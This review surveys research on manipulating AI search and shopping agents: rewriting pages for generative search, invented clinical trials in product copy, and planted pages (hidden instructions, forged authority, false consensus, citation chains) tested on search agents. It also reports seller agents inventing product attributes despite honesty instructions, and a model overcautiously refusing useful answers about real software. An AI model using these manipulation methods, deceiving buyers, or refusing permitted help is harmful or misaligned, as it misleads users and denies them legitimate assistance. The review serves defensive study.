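For each of 2,700 queries, the researchers picked a page that had reached the last stage, rewrote it without looking at the query, put it back in the collection and reran the search. Averaged over ten rewriting methods, changing the body text made a page 9% less likely to be among the top 20 at retrieval, 16% less likely to be in the top ten after reranking, and 6% less likely to be cited. One reason is that a rewrite that replaces "eating" with "alimentary routines" no longer matches the words people type. With a retriever that compares meanings instead of words, the average loss at retrieval was only 2%.

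The authoritative rewrite did less damage than most. It reduced retrieval by 1%, presence in the top ten by 9% and citations by 3%. The 9% is hard to interpret because every page started in the top ten and could only stay there or drop out. None of the ten methods was a neutral edit, such as the thank-you line in Wan's experiment, so the results don't show how many pages would drop out after any change at all.

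Shopping was the only one of nine domains in which every method reduced citations. Kim and colleagues suggest that product pages are already well organised for customers, and that rewriting them moves them away from the casual tone of shopping queries.

Martinez uses a simple identity to show how a rewrite can help at one stage and hurt overall:

p(cited) = p(system searches) × p(page retrieved | system searches) × p(page cited | page retrieved)

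Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system always searches, retrieves the vacuum page half the time, and cites it in 30% of the answers for which it was retrieved. The page is then cited in 15% of all answers. If an authoritative rewrite raises the citation rate to 33% but cuts retrieval from 50% to 45%, the page is cited in 14.9% of all answers. A study that kept the page in the context would report a 10% relative gain, while the seller would see no benefit. Systems also don't always search, and in one study that Martinez reviewed, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs.

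Martinez thinks this resolves the apparent contradiction between the early gains and the later losses. It does explain how a method can succeed in Aggarwal's setup and fail in SAGEO Arena. But Puerto and Bagga also put the page in the context in their tests, so their results need other explanations, such as the different measures, models and rewriters. For authoritative tone, there is little contradiction to resolve, since Aggarwal and colleagues found no significant gain from it.

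### Confident tone and checkable evidence

An agent can check added statistics and quotations against their sources, which it can't do with a confident tone.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction when they classify GEO edits in *Humanity's Last Choice*. They put changes to wording and tone in one category, changes to claims and evidence in another, and references and credentials in a third. An edit can belong to more than one category. For example, making a sentence more confident changes its wording but may also strengthen its factual claim.

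The clearest evidence in favour of confident wording comes from the two-page contests, where models generally preferred a confident page to a heavily hedged one. For GPT-5.2, the odds were 4.75 to 1. But the example of a hedged page describes a device that "might possibly" clean with "what could be around" a certain suction power, while the confident page just gives the figure. Models may therefore prefer the confident page because it commits to an answer. When Vishwakarma and colleagues compared neutral with promotional pages, all six models leaned towards the neutral one, although the difference was significant in only two or three. Vague wording evidently can hurt a page, but sales language seems to add little if the page already states its facts plainly.

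Evidence did better in the same contests, where pages that supported their claims with tests or certifications beat pages that didn't. Results elsewhere are less consistent. Adding statistics came second in the 2023 experiment, but in Puerto and colleagues' tests it moved pages down by 0.53 places on web questions and 0.80 on debates. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that added statistics had a visibility score of 19.85 on Gemini with Aggarwal's queries, compared with 22.11 for an authoritative tone. Fluent writing and quotations scored higher than both.

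Martinez notes that the experiment also didn't strongly require the added evidence to be accurate. One of Aggarwal's example rewrites added a claim of a "staggering" 70% increase in the use of robots to a page about work. The gains therefore came from text that looked like evidence, whether or not it was true. A dishonest seller might do better by inventing a test result, a tactic tested in a later experiment on skincare products, than by sounding confident.

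### What this means for stock phrases

Martinez rates the support for authoritative tone as "weak and unstable" and warns against confusing confidence with evidence. So the claim that stock phrases alone generally sway an agent is poorly supported. On shopping requests, the closest match to a seller's page, an authoritative rewrite lowered a product's rank more often than it raised it.

However, none of the studies tested adding a single phrase like "the industry-standard solution". They tested rewrites of whole pages, which can also remove useful details or words that match the query. Inserting one phrase would avoid those losses, so its effect could be slightly better than the averages suggest, but it could also be too small to notice.

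The results also do not contradict the experiments in which a physician's opinion or a "verified source" label changed a model's answer. Those labels identified who was making a claim, whereas an authoritative rewrite changes only how the page sounds, without attributing its claims to anyone else. Franklin and colleagues' category of biased phrasing covers both, but the evidence that source labels influence models is much stronger.

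The effect also varied widely between pages. In Puerto and colleagues' retail test, the authoritative rewrite raised pages by an average of 0.11 places, with a standard deviation of 1.18, so some pages rose by a place or more while others fell.

Bagga and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise the instruction to write in a confident, assertive tone, based on how the rewritten listings ranked. The average result across the five ranking models improved from a loss of 0.64 places to a gain of 0.12. They did the same with the other fourteen rules of thumb, and the revised instructions became more alike, with requirements for accurate facts, words that buyers were likely to use and a layout that was easy to scan.

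A separate test started with listings that used extreme superlatives and guarantees, and the optimiser was told to avoid detection as well as improve the ranking. At first, all five models flagged every listing as questionable, and GPT-5 moved them down by an average of 4.14 places. By the end, the optimiser had replaced the superlatives with careful, factual prose. The models then flagged fewer than 8% of the listings, and GPT-5 moved them up by an average of 0.52 places.

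## Invented evidence and sales language in skincare recommendations

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested how much invented evidence, such as a made-up clinical trial, helps an unknown skincare brand compete with a famous one, and compared this with the effect of ordinary sales language.

### An earlier test with fictional products

In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) had already compared ten kinds of persuasion in product descriptions. They gave six models a list of ten fictional products, such as coffee machines, and asked them for suggestions. Then they changed one product's description, either by adding a sentence or by having a model rewrite it, and measured how often the models recommended that product over 100 runs.

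Claims of popularity (social proof) raised recommendation rates most reliably. Adding one sentence that called a coffee machine the most popular choice made Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommend it more often, by an average of 42 percentage points. The paper's averages include only products with a statistically significant change (eight of ten here), which makes weak effects look stronger than they are. Offering a coffee machine only to selected customers lowered its recommendation rate by 24 to 30 points, and warnings that few were left usually lowered it too, although both are standard sales tactics with people.

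Authority language had no consistent effect. With Claude 3.7, it lowered the recommendation rate of one coffee machine by 20 points and raised that of one camera by 20. Chu and Hou say the paper found that authority language shifted recommendations most, but in the paper's results social proof had the largest effect. The authority text cited no study and contained only a claim that experts trusted the product.

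In five of the six models, advertising a discount without lowering the price raised the recommendation rate more than halving the price did, at least among the products whose rate changed significantly. The sample answers in the paper rank the machines by star rating, with the most expensive first. When price affects the ranking so little, a cheaper product won't be recommended much more often.

### One famous brand and nine unknown ones

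Each of Chu and Hou's lists had ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from fictional brands. They dropped any fictional name that had more than 100 Google results or that the models associated with a specific product. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. The user was always a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin, writing in English or Chinese.

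When all ten products had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, the real brand won all 670 valid trials. If names had no effect, it would have won about 67.

This preference was easy to overturn. In direct comparisons, the real brand won only 3% of trials when its specifications were worse than its rival's. An unknown brand needed a lead of only about 0.075 stars to win half the time. A smaller test with USB cables and batteries gave similar results. Chu and Hou conclude that the models use a familiar name as a tiebreaker, which is not irrational when the products are otherwise equal.

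### Five kinds of persuasive copy

If any visible difference breaks the tie, persuasive copy might too. Chu and Hou gave the models two products with identical specifications, one from the real brand and one from a fictional brand, and added a few lines of copy to the fictional brand's product. Without the copy, the models chose the fictional brand about 4% of the time.

The authority copy credited certified dermatologists and cited a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants. Social proof described thousands of positive reviews and a high share of users who saw an improvement. Anchoring compared the product with others at two or three times the price, scarcity mentioned small batches that sell out, and loss aversion warned of the damage that skin suffers without the product. These are the shares of trials that the fictional brand won:

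| Added copy | All three | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 73.3% | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Social proof | 50.7% | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Anchoring | 12.9% | 0% | 34% | 3% |
| Scarcity | 11.6% | 0% | 32% | 1% |
| Loss aversion | 9.6% | 0% | 25% | 2% |

The gap between the first two rows and the other three is reliable. The order of the first two is less certain, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (58.9–86.7% for authority and 33.5–67.5% for social proof). Much of the difference between them comes from Claude, which mostly ignored claims of popularity but often accepted the trial.

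Only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the three models, responded much to sales pressure. Newer versions have since replaced all three and may be harder to influence. But Gemini 3 Flash, which is much newer than GPT-4o-mini, was the easiest to influence with an invented trial.

The prompt probably increased the sales copy's influence. It told the models to choose by description, price, rating and review count. The last three were identical, so the description was the only one of these criteria that distinguished the products, though their brand names also differed.

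### How much of the effect is tone

Chu and Hou also tested a weaker and a stronger version of the authority copy:

| Authority copy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle: dermatologists contributed to the formula | 13.8% | 15.0% | 11.7% |
| Moderate: certified dermatologists and a trial | 55.0% | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| Aggressive: a famous university, a journal, an award and near-unanimous expert approval | 8.8% | 92.5% | 100% |

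Chu and Hou call this a scale of intensity, but the versions differ in what they claim as well as how strongly. The subtle version sounds authoritative but cites no study, and it did about as well as scarcity. Most of the effect appeared only when the copy included specific, false evidence. Chu and Hou say they used made-up claims to find the upper limit of such copy's effect. Their 73.3% therefore measures how models respond to false evidence. It doesn't contradict the weak results for authoritative rewrites, which mainly changed the tone.

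It also explains why authority came first here and not in the earlier experiment, where the experts had no trial to point to.

The fictional brand's win rate with Claude fell from 55.0% to 8.8% when the claims became aggressive. When Chu and Hou combined authority with social proof, its win rate fell to 21.2% with Claude but rose to 91.2% with GPT-4o-mini. They suggest that the combination looked too good to be true to Claude. This explanation is plausible, but they treat it as exploratory, and three levels of copy are too few to establish how the win rate changes as claims get stronger. Even if Claude becomes suspicious of extravagant claims, a dishonest seller can invent a more modest trial.

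### Converting copy into stars

To show what the copy is worth, Chu and Hou asked what real improvement would have had the same effect. They had already measured how often a fictional brand beat the real one at different ratings, with no persuasive copy:

| Lead in rating | Fictional brand wins |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| 0.1 stars | 64.3% |
| 0.2 stars | 76.7% |

Authority copy won 73.3% of trials, which lies between the last two rows. Assuming a straight line between them, the equivalent lead is:

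0.1 + 0.1 × (73.3 − 64.3) / (76.7 − 64.3) ≈ 0.17 stars

So a cream rated 4.5 stars with an invented trial would do about as well as one rated 4.67 without a trial. By the same method, an invented trial has the same effect as cutting the price by 15.3% or having 1.92 times as many reviews. Social proof has about the same effect as an extra 0.08 stars, and the other three kinds of copy about 0.01 stars each.

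The figure is less precise than it looks. The lower end of the confidence interval for authority, 58.9%, converts to about 0.09 stars. The upper end, 86.7%, has no equivalent in stars, because even products with the largest lead in the experiment won only about 75% of trials.

The models also differed in a way the average doesn't show. Authority copy with an invented trial influenced GPT-4o-mini less than a 0.1-star lead in rating did, but it influenced Claude more than any lead Chu and Hou tested. GPT-4o-mini chose the fictional brand 92% of the time when the brand led by 0.1 stars and 69% of the time when it had the copy. Claude chose it 55% of the time with the copy and never more than about 43% of the time with a rating lead.

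Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price increase one sentence of sales copy could offset. They showed models two equivalent products, added the sentence to one of them, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. For headphones, a plain statement that audio experts recommended the product offset a price increase of 19.8% for GPT-4o, or about $26 on a $130 pair, but only 1.6% for Claude Sonnet. Claude preferred the recommended headphones when the prices were equal but switched as soon as the other pair was slightly cheaper. A scarcity claim offset at most 2% for any of the six models tested.

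This endorsement cited no study either, but it worked much better on GPT-4o than Chu and Hou's subtle copy did on any of their models, probably because neither pair of headphones came from a famous brand, so the sentence had no strong preference to overcome. The effect also depended on the experts' field. The sentence was worth only 1.9% when audio experts recommended a coffee machine, compared with 21.6% for experts in the right field.

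Buecheler and colleagues tested combinations of different kinds of copy only on GPT-4o. The effects roughly added up, with no sign of the suspicion that Claude seemed to show. The two results are compatible because they come from different models.

### When every seller does it

In their last experiment, Chu and Hou went back to ten products and varied how many of the nine fictional brands used the moderate authority copy. The real brand always kept its neutral description. These are its shares of the recommendations:

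| Rivals using the copy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 14.3% | 19.8% |
| 3 | 71.9% | 21.9% | 71.9% | 55.0% |
| 6 | 89.4% | 46.9% | 91.2% | 75.4% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 84.9% | 93.8% |

A single rival took about 80% of the recommendations, four times the real brand's share. With nine rivals, the real brand's share recovered to 93.8%. It would have been less than 3% if each rival had kept that four-to-one advantage, so the rivals' claims must have weakened one another. Chu and Hou publish only one wording for the moderate copy, and nine creams that all cite a 120-person trial with the same result look like boilerplate. The rivals might have kept more of their advantage if each had invented a different trial.

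Chu and Hou describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Suppose ten equal sellers each have 10% of sales. The only seller to invent a trial would take sales from the other nine, and the only one to refuse would lose sales, so all ten invent trials. Each still has 10% of sales, but has now paid for the marketing copy and risks a penalty for false advertising.

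The nine fictional brands fit this description only in part. Using the copy was always the better choice for them, since brands without it won none of the 1,414 trials in which they faced a rival with it. But they had also won nothing when no brand used the copy, so a brand that held out lost nothing it had before. When all nine used it, they shared 6.2% of the recommendations, or about 0.7% each, slightly more than before. The advantage of moving early disappeared as others followed. A lone adopter got 80.2% of the recommendations, three got 15.0% each, and six got 4.1% each. The dilemma would be real for sellers who start with sales to lose, like the ten in Puerto and colleagues' retail test, whose gains vanished when they all adopted the same method.

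The buyers in this experiment lost nothing measurable, because the products were identical. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm to buyers in a market with newer models and products that differed. Ten tools advertised as providing Amazon data competed for questions from two buyer agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each tool had its own seller agent, whose only instruction was to get the tool selected more often. The buyers saw the tools' descriptions under random code names, and the researchers knew from test runs which questions each tool could answer.

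Sellers running on all five models began to overstate what their tools could do. With four of the models, buyers still found capable tools. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools, and the buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to chance. Unlike the models in the skincare test, which could choose a famous name, these buyers had no names to go by and chose whichever tool was listed first.

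Telling sellers' agents to be honest may not be enough. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found that AI merchants under competitive pressure invented product attributes in 63–80% of listings despite an instruction to be truthful. A marketplace usually can't check every claim, so they propose a penalty that depends only on complaints:

loss of reputation = *c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

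Here *D* is the seller's complaint rate and *τ* is roughly the rate of mistaken complaints against honest sellers, so honest sellers lose nothing. The seller's current reputation *r* runs from 0 to 1, and the penalty rises with *r* because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. The constant *c* sets the overall severity. With the paper's value of 3.6 for *λ*, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as a seller with a reputation of 0 for the same excess of complaints.

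In simulated markets, this protected buyers better than the other policies tested. Skincare would be a hard case for it, though, because someone whose skin doesn't improve has no way of knowing that the trial never took place, whereas people can tell when a "waterproof" bag leaks.

### Unequal products and real searches

Persuasive copy is most likely to change a recommendation when the products have identical specifications. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on a slightly worse product in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* In their shopping test, one product met all of the shopper's requirements and the others each missed one. Claiming high sales for one of the weaker products reduced the share of correct choices by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points across four models. Attributing the weaker product to an invented prestigious brand reduced it by 5.5 to 10 points.

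Only a recruitment task with GPT-4o varied the size of the quality gap between the best candidate and the others. When the best candidate met one more of three criteria than the others, a false recommendation from an authority reduced correct choices by 11.5 points. When the best candidate met two more, it made no difference. Persuasion can therefore change the choice when one option is slightly better, but a larger gap seems to protect against it.

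One added sentence also has less effect on real listings. A claim of popularity significantly raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation rate for all ten fictional coffee machines, but for only three of ten laptops from Amazon. Filandrianos and colleagues point out that real descriptions are much longer and already contain sales language. Still, according to *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, agents browsing a realistic web shop, rather than choosing from a short list, also changed their choices substantially in response to psychological nudges, prices and ratings.

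Chu and Hou's main experiments had no search stage, but they added one in a small follow-up with two kinds of product. It scored ten listings by how closely their meaning matched the user's request and passed only the top five to the model. The famous real brand's listing ranked 8.5 on average. When no listing contained persuasive copy, the brand's listing never reached the model, and its share of recommendations fell from 100% without the search stage to zero with it.

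The authority copy made almost no difference to the search results. It raised a listing's similarity score by 0.003 on average, and listings that used it reached the top five 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by chance. When the search returned all ten listings, the brand with the invented trial received 81% of the recommendations, almost the same share as without a search.

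## Forged authority and false consensus tested on thirteen search agents

Chu and Hou put their invented trial in the seller's own listing. A dishonest seller can also publish pages that seem to come from other sources, such as a research institute, a news site or customers on a forum. Chen and colleagues built a test called SearchGEO to measure how often such pages lead a search agent to endorse an invented product or service. They published results for 13 models in June 2026.

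### Planted pages among real search results

The test has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each one, the researchers prepared a correct reference answer and a false claim that the attacker wants the agent to endorse. For a question about supplements for type 2 diabetes, for instance, the false claim is that clinical evidence supports an invented supplement.

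The agent can search any number of times, but a program between it and the search engine controls which results it gets. The first search always returns up to ten stored Google results for the question, with the attacker's pages replacing the top one or the top three. Later searches on much the same subject can also return planted pages. If a search differs enough from the stored ones, the program passes it to the live search engine, which returns no planted pages. An agent can therefore avoid the planted pages by searching for something different, as it could on the real web.

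The researchers compared six manipulations:

- **Hidden instruction:** the page looks harmless in a browser, but its code contains an instruction telling AI systems to favour the product.
- **Hidden evidence:** the same page has a false statement of fact in the same hiding places.
- **Misleading snippet:** the summary in the search results promotes the product, but the page itself never mentions it.
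- **Forged authority:** one page appears to come from an institution or an expert and recommends the product.
- **False consensus:** three pages of different types, such as a review, a forum thread and a news article, recommend the product without referring to one another.
- **Citation chain:** an authoritative-looking page makes the claim, a review cites that page, and a forum post cites both.

Chen and colleagues count the first two as variants of one type, so their taxonomy has five types. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the planted pages to match the depth and credibility of the real results, and people then edited them. The background facts are meant to be true, and only the claim about the product is meant to be false.

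Each model faced every question seven times, once with each manipulation and once with clean results. That makes 308 cases per model, of which 264 are attacks.

GPT-5.4-mini also judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim. An answer that suggested the supplement counted as a success for the attacker, even if it told the user to ask a doctor first. An answer that rejected the supplement or never mentioned it counted as a failure. After the researchers corrected one mistaken label, none of the 572 clean runs counted as an endorsement, which is good evidence that the planted pages caused the endorsements in the other runs.

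GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers and was also one of the 13 models tested, which is a weakness of the evaluation. Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's own answers and agreed with the original verdict every time. But GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the false claim in only two of its 264 attack cases, so the sample can't have contained many difficult decisions. Most of the borderline answers probably came from other models, which this check did not cover.

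### Instructions and evidence

These are the percentages of cases in which the agent endorsed the false claim, averaged over all 13 models and for four of them:

| Manipulation | Planted pages | Average | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Hidden evidence | 1 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
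| Misleading snippet | 1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Forged authority | 1 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 27.3 |
| False consensus | 3 | 24.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 34.1 | 72.7 |
| Citation chain | 3 | 37.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| All attacks | | 13.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 20.1 | 31.4 |

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by separating an instruction layer (text that gives orders) from an evidence layer (text that changes what the agent believes). They argue that safety training works mainly at the instruction layer, where a model can recognise an order from a stranger and refuse it. A false consensus contains no order to refuse. The agent looks up what people recommend, as the user asked, and gets the wrong answer because the recommendations are fake.

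The distinction between instructions and evidence is useful, but the gap between 0.3% and 37.2% exaggerates its effect. The hidden instruction was on one page and invisible to a human reader, while the citation chain took up three pages in plain view. The researchers didn't test an instruction in plain view, so the closest comparison is between the first two rows, where only the hidden text differs. Hidden instructions succeeded in 2 of 572 cases and hidden evidence in 14, 8 of them with Gemini 3 Flash. Evidence did work better than instructions, but most of the gap must come from other differences, such as how visible the evidence was and how well sourced it looked.

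The last two manipulations are easier to compare because both use three pages. The review and the forum post in a citation chain depend on the first page, so a careful reader would give the chain less weight than three separate recommendations. But the citation chain worked better than the false consensus on most models, and at least as well on every model from a developer other than Google. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models need an authority as well as agreement before they endorse something unfamiliar.

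The citation chain's success rate also varied by subject. It was 65.7% on consumer technology, 42.0% on law, 23.1% on health and 18.2% on finance. Perhaps developers train their models to be more careful with medical and financial advice.

### How the resistant models differed

Each developer's cheaper models mostly did worse than its more expensive ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the false claim in 12.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. DeepSeek's V4 Flash did so in 20.1% and its V4 Pro in 9.1%. Chen and colleagues worry that safety is coming to depend on price without users knowing it.

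The three models the researchers examined most closely resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per case, and the researchers think it relied on information from its training. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches, more than any other model, but still endorsed more false claims than the other two, so searching more is evidently not enough to prevent these errors.

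Claude's zeros are also less certain than they look, because each manipulation had only 44 questions. A model that fell for 6% of such attacks would still have about a 7% chance of resisting all 44.

### Three sources and three copies

Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. One page from the false consensus succeeded in 39% of cases, two in 55% and three in 77%. But showing the same forged institutional page two or three times worked about as well as showing it once. Moving the planted pages down the search results made no significant difference.

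Giving more weight to several sources makes sense if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent starts out 10% sure that a supplement works, and that a favourable page is three times as likely to exist if it does. Each independent page then multiplies the odds by three:

odds after *n* pages = (0.1 / 0.9) × 3ⁿ

The probability rises to 25% after one page, 50% after two and 75% after three. But if one person wrote all three pages, the second and third add no evidence, so the probability should stay at 25%. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates this error. As the number of reports from a single origin grew, calculations that assumed the reports were independent became increasingly overconfident, while those that accounted for the shared origin stayed accurate.

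Gemini 3 Flash apparently discounted identical copies of a page but not different-looking pages from the same attacker. The comparison is imperfect because the repeated page was a forged authority, while the distinct pages came from the false consensus. A single consensus page was also more effective than a forged institutional page had been in the main test (39% against 27%).

An attacker may not need distinct arguments. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models groups of web paragraphs that opposed their initial answer to a yes-or-no question. Distinct paragraphs changed the answer in 63–68% of cases, but paraphrases of a single paragraph changed it in 70–77%. Paraphrases are much harder to recognise as copies than exact repeats, and Naphade left out the web addresses and dates that might have helped, which may explain the apparent conflict with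 the SearchGEO result. *EchoSpec* (2026), a study of how to train search agents against such copies, cites a finding that research agents treat paraphrases of a false claim as independent sources.

Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, tested more directly whether models notice a shared origin. They wrote 100 pairs of page sets about invented facts, all in the same neutral style. The two sets in a pair differed in just two citations, so that the pages in one set depended on a single origin and those in the other on two independent ones. The researchers counted how often a model presented the claim as established:

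| Model | One origin | Two origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 |

Of the twelve models tested, only the first three in the table changed their answers much. The others sometimes saw the problem. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 correctly identified the shared origin in 91 of the 100 sets, but it still presented the claim as established in 89. Zhu and colleagues' research agents had the same gap between recognising a problem and acting on it.

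The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is surprising, given its perfect record in SearchGEO. In another part of Jiao and colleagues' test, the text of the original page revealed how weak the page was, and the model presented none of 100 claims as established. It seems to respond more to how a page reads than to who cites whom. If so, its resistance in SearchGEO may have depended on the planted pages looking suspicious.

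In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, adoption of the false conclusion rose by only 6.3 percentage points when the number of documents increased from one to three, and more documents didn't raise it further. A single imitation research paper may have been convincing enough. The exception was Google's Gemini Deep Research, where adoption doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three. Its adoption rate also depended much more on the institution's prestige, falling from 54% for the most prestigious sources to 8% for the least, compared with a fall from 61.0% to 46.2% for the open-source agents.

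### Answers that moved without endorsing the claim

A yes-or-no score misses answers that move towards the attacker's claim but stop short of endorsing it. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4-mini also place each answer on a scale from 0, where it agrees with the reference answer, to 1, where the false claim has replaced it. They then compared this with the same model's answer to the same question without planted pages:

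shift = score with planted pages − score with clean results

They counted a shift of at least 0.3 in a failed attack as a "silent shift". Of the 2,973 failed attacks, 183 (6.2%) produced one. The rate was 15.0% for the citation chain, 9.6% for forged authority and 8.8% for false consensus, but under 3% for the other three manipulations.

Hidden text and misleading snippets hardly ever worked, so most of their silent shifts are probably ordinary variation between two runs. Subtracting that variation from the citation chain's rate leaves about 12 percentage points, which is still substantial.

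But the scale has problems. Some failed attacks had shifts above 0.9, which should mean that the answer recommended the product, but the judge had decided that it didn't. Some silent shifts may therefore be contradictions between the judge's two verdicts. Another 38 answers scored at least 0.5 with no planted pages, mainly on health questions where the reference answer was more cautious than current medical guidelines.

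On the consumer technology questions, the researchers also asked each model, without mentioning an attack, to rate the credibility of its own answers from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.4-mini rated the same answers. When the attack failed, the two ratings were close, at 0.80 from the model itself and 0.75 from GPT-5.4-mini. When it succeeded, the models rated their own answers 0.61 on average, while GPT-5.4-mini rated them only 0.30.

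The models rated their manipulated answers lower, but not by nearly as much as an outside model did. This makes any safety check that asks an agent to review its own work less reliable. The gap doesn't show that models favour their own answers, because a vulnerable model might rate another model's manipulated answer just as generously. Most of the successful attacks were on vulnerable models, while GPT-5.4-mini, the outside model, rarely fell for these claims.

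### A warning and an agent framework

The researchers tried two changes on three of the more vulnerable models. One was a warning in the prompt, based on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice for software developers. It told the agent to rank sources by reliability, find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat all web content as potentially hostile. The other was to run the model inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that supplies its own instructions and tools. These are the overall attack success rates:

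| Model | No change | Warning | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

With Gemini 3 Flash, the warning stopped hidden evidence completely and reduced the success rate of false consensus from 72.7% to 54.5%. It did not reduce the success rate of the citation chain, which was 68.2% with the warning and 65.9% without it. Many of these attacks may still have worked because three planted pages can appear to satisfy a rule about finding two or three independent sources.

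Forged authority succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash in 12 of 44 cases without OpenClaw and 26 of 44 with it, but OpenClaw made the attack less effective against the other two models. Chen and colleagues did not isolate which part of OpenClaw caused these changes.

The researchers also had to tell the agents to search. With OpenClaw's default settings, Gemini 3 Flash searched in only 29% of cases and MiniMax M2.7 in 0.3%. An agent that doesn't search can't read a planted page, so people using the default settings might encounter fewer of these attacks than the table suggests. But their answers would also lack current information.

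### Rejecting software that exists

A model can avoid every invented product by rejecting everything unfamiliar. To see whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 was doing this, the researchers asked it ten questions about skills, add-ons that let the OpenClaw assistant do new kinds of work. The questions involved high-stakes tasks, such as booking travel without supervision.

With clean search results, Claude gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions, and in eight it wrongly rejected OpenClaw itself or the option of using one of its skills. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When the researchers planted a false consensus in favour of an invented skill, Claude correctly rejected the skill all ten times, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and gave the user the command to install it.

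GPT-5.4-mini had endorsed the false claim in only 0.8% of the main test's attacks, but in 18 cases covering OpenClaw and two other platforms, it accepted 17 invented skills. The newer GPT-5.5 had the same weakness and accepted 16, while Claude accepted none. One guess is that GPT-5.4-mini resisted in the main test because it already knew the established products, and had little to rely on when asked about add-ons for new software.

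Claude's mistaken rejections seem to depend on the stakes. When the researchers changed four tasks so that the assistant would only read information, Claude no longer rejected OpenClaw, though it still gave no useful answer in three of them. It also made no mistaken rejections in three clean tests with another agent platform or eight with ordinary developer tools. These samples are too small to estimate how often the problem occurs.

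### Getting into the results

SearchGEO assumes that planted pages reach the search results, and paid networks do achieve this. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced one network that had published promotional articles through 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms. Across nine AI search engines from the US and China, 4.5% to 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve came from this network, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it.

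That makes it realistic to assume an agent will sometimes read such a page. It doesn't show how often one attacker gets three pages into the same set of results, which the two most successful manipulations require.

### A reversed ranking and newer models

Another test from June 2026 ranked some of the same models almost in reverse. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, asked 12 models for product recommendations and gave them ten real Chinese web pages for each request. In the top three pages, they replaced the main brand name with an invented one. These are the attack success rates for the four models that appear in both tests:

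| Model | SearchGEO | Replaced brand names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 13.3% |

The tests differ in language, products and scoring, and Luo and Chen's models couldn't search for more information. But one result suggests why Claude did so much worse. When Luo and Chen replaced whole pages with invented reviews, the attack became more effective against every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended fewer fake products. A model that is good at spotting fabricated pages can still miss one changed name on a genuine page, because the rest of the page is real. A low score in SearchGEO therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from false evidence in general.

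The results of the two tests also differ on position. Luo and Chen found that a single altered page fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases when it was at the top of the list, but had almost no effect lower down. Chen and colleagues moved three pages at a time, and three pages that recommend the same unfamiliar product may stand out wherever they are.

In Luo and Chen's test, warning models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to look for agreement between sources raised the attack's success rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luo and Chen suggest that the warning made models examine a brand name they would otherwise have ignored.

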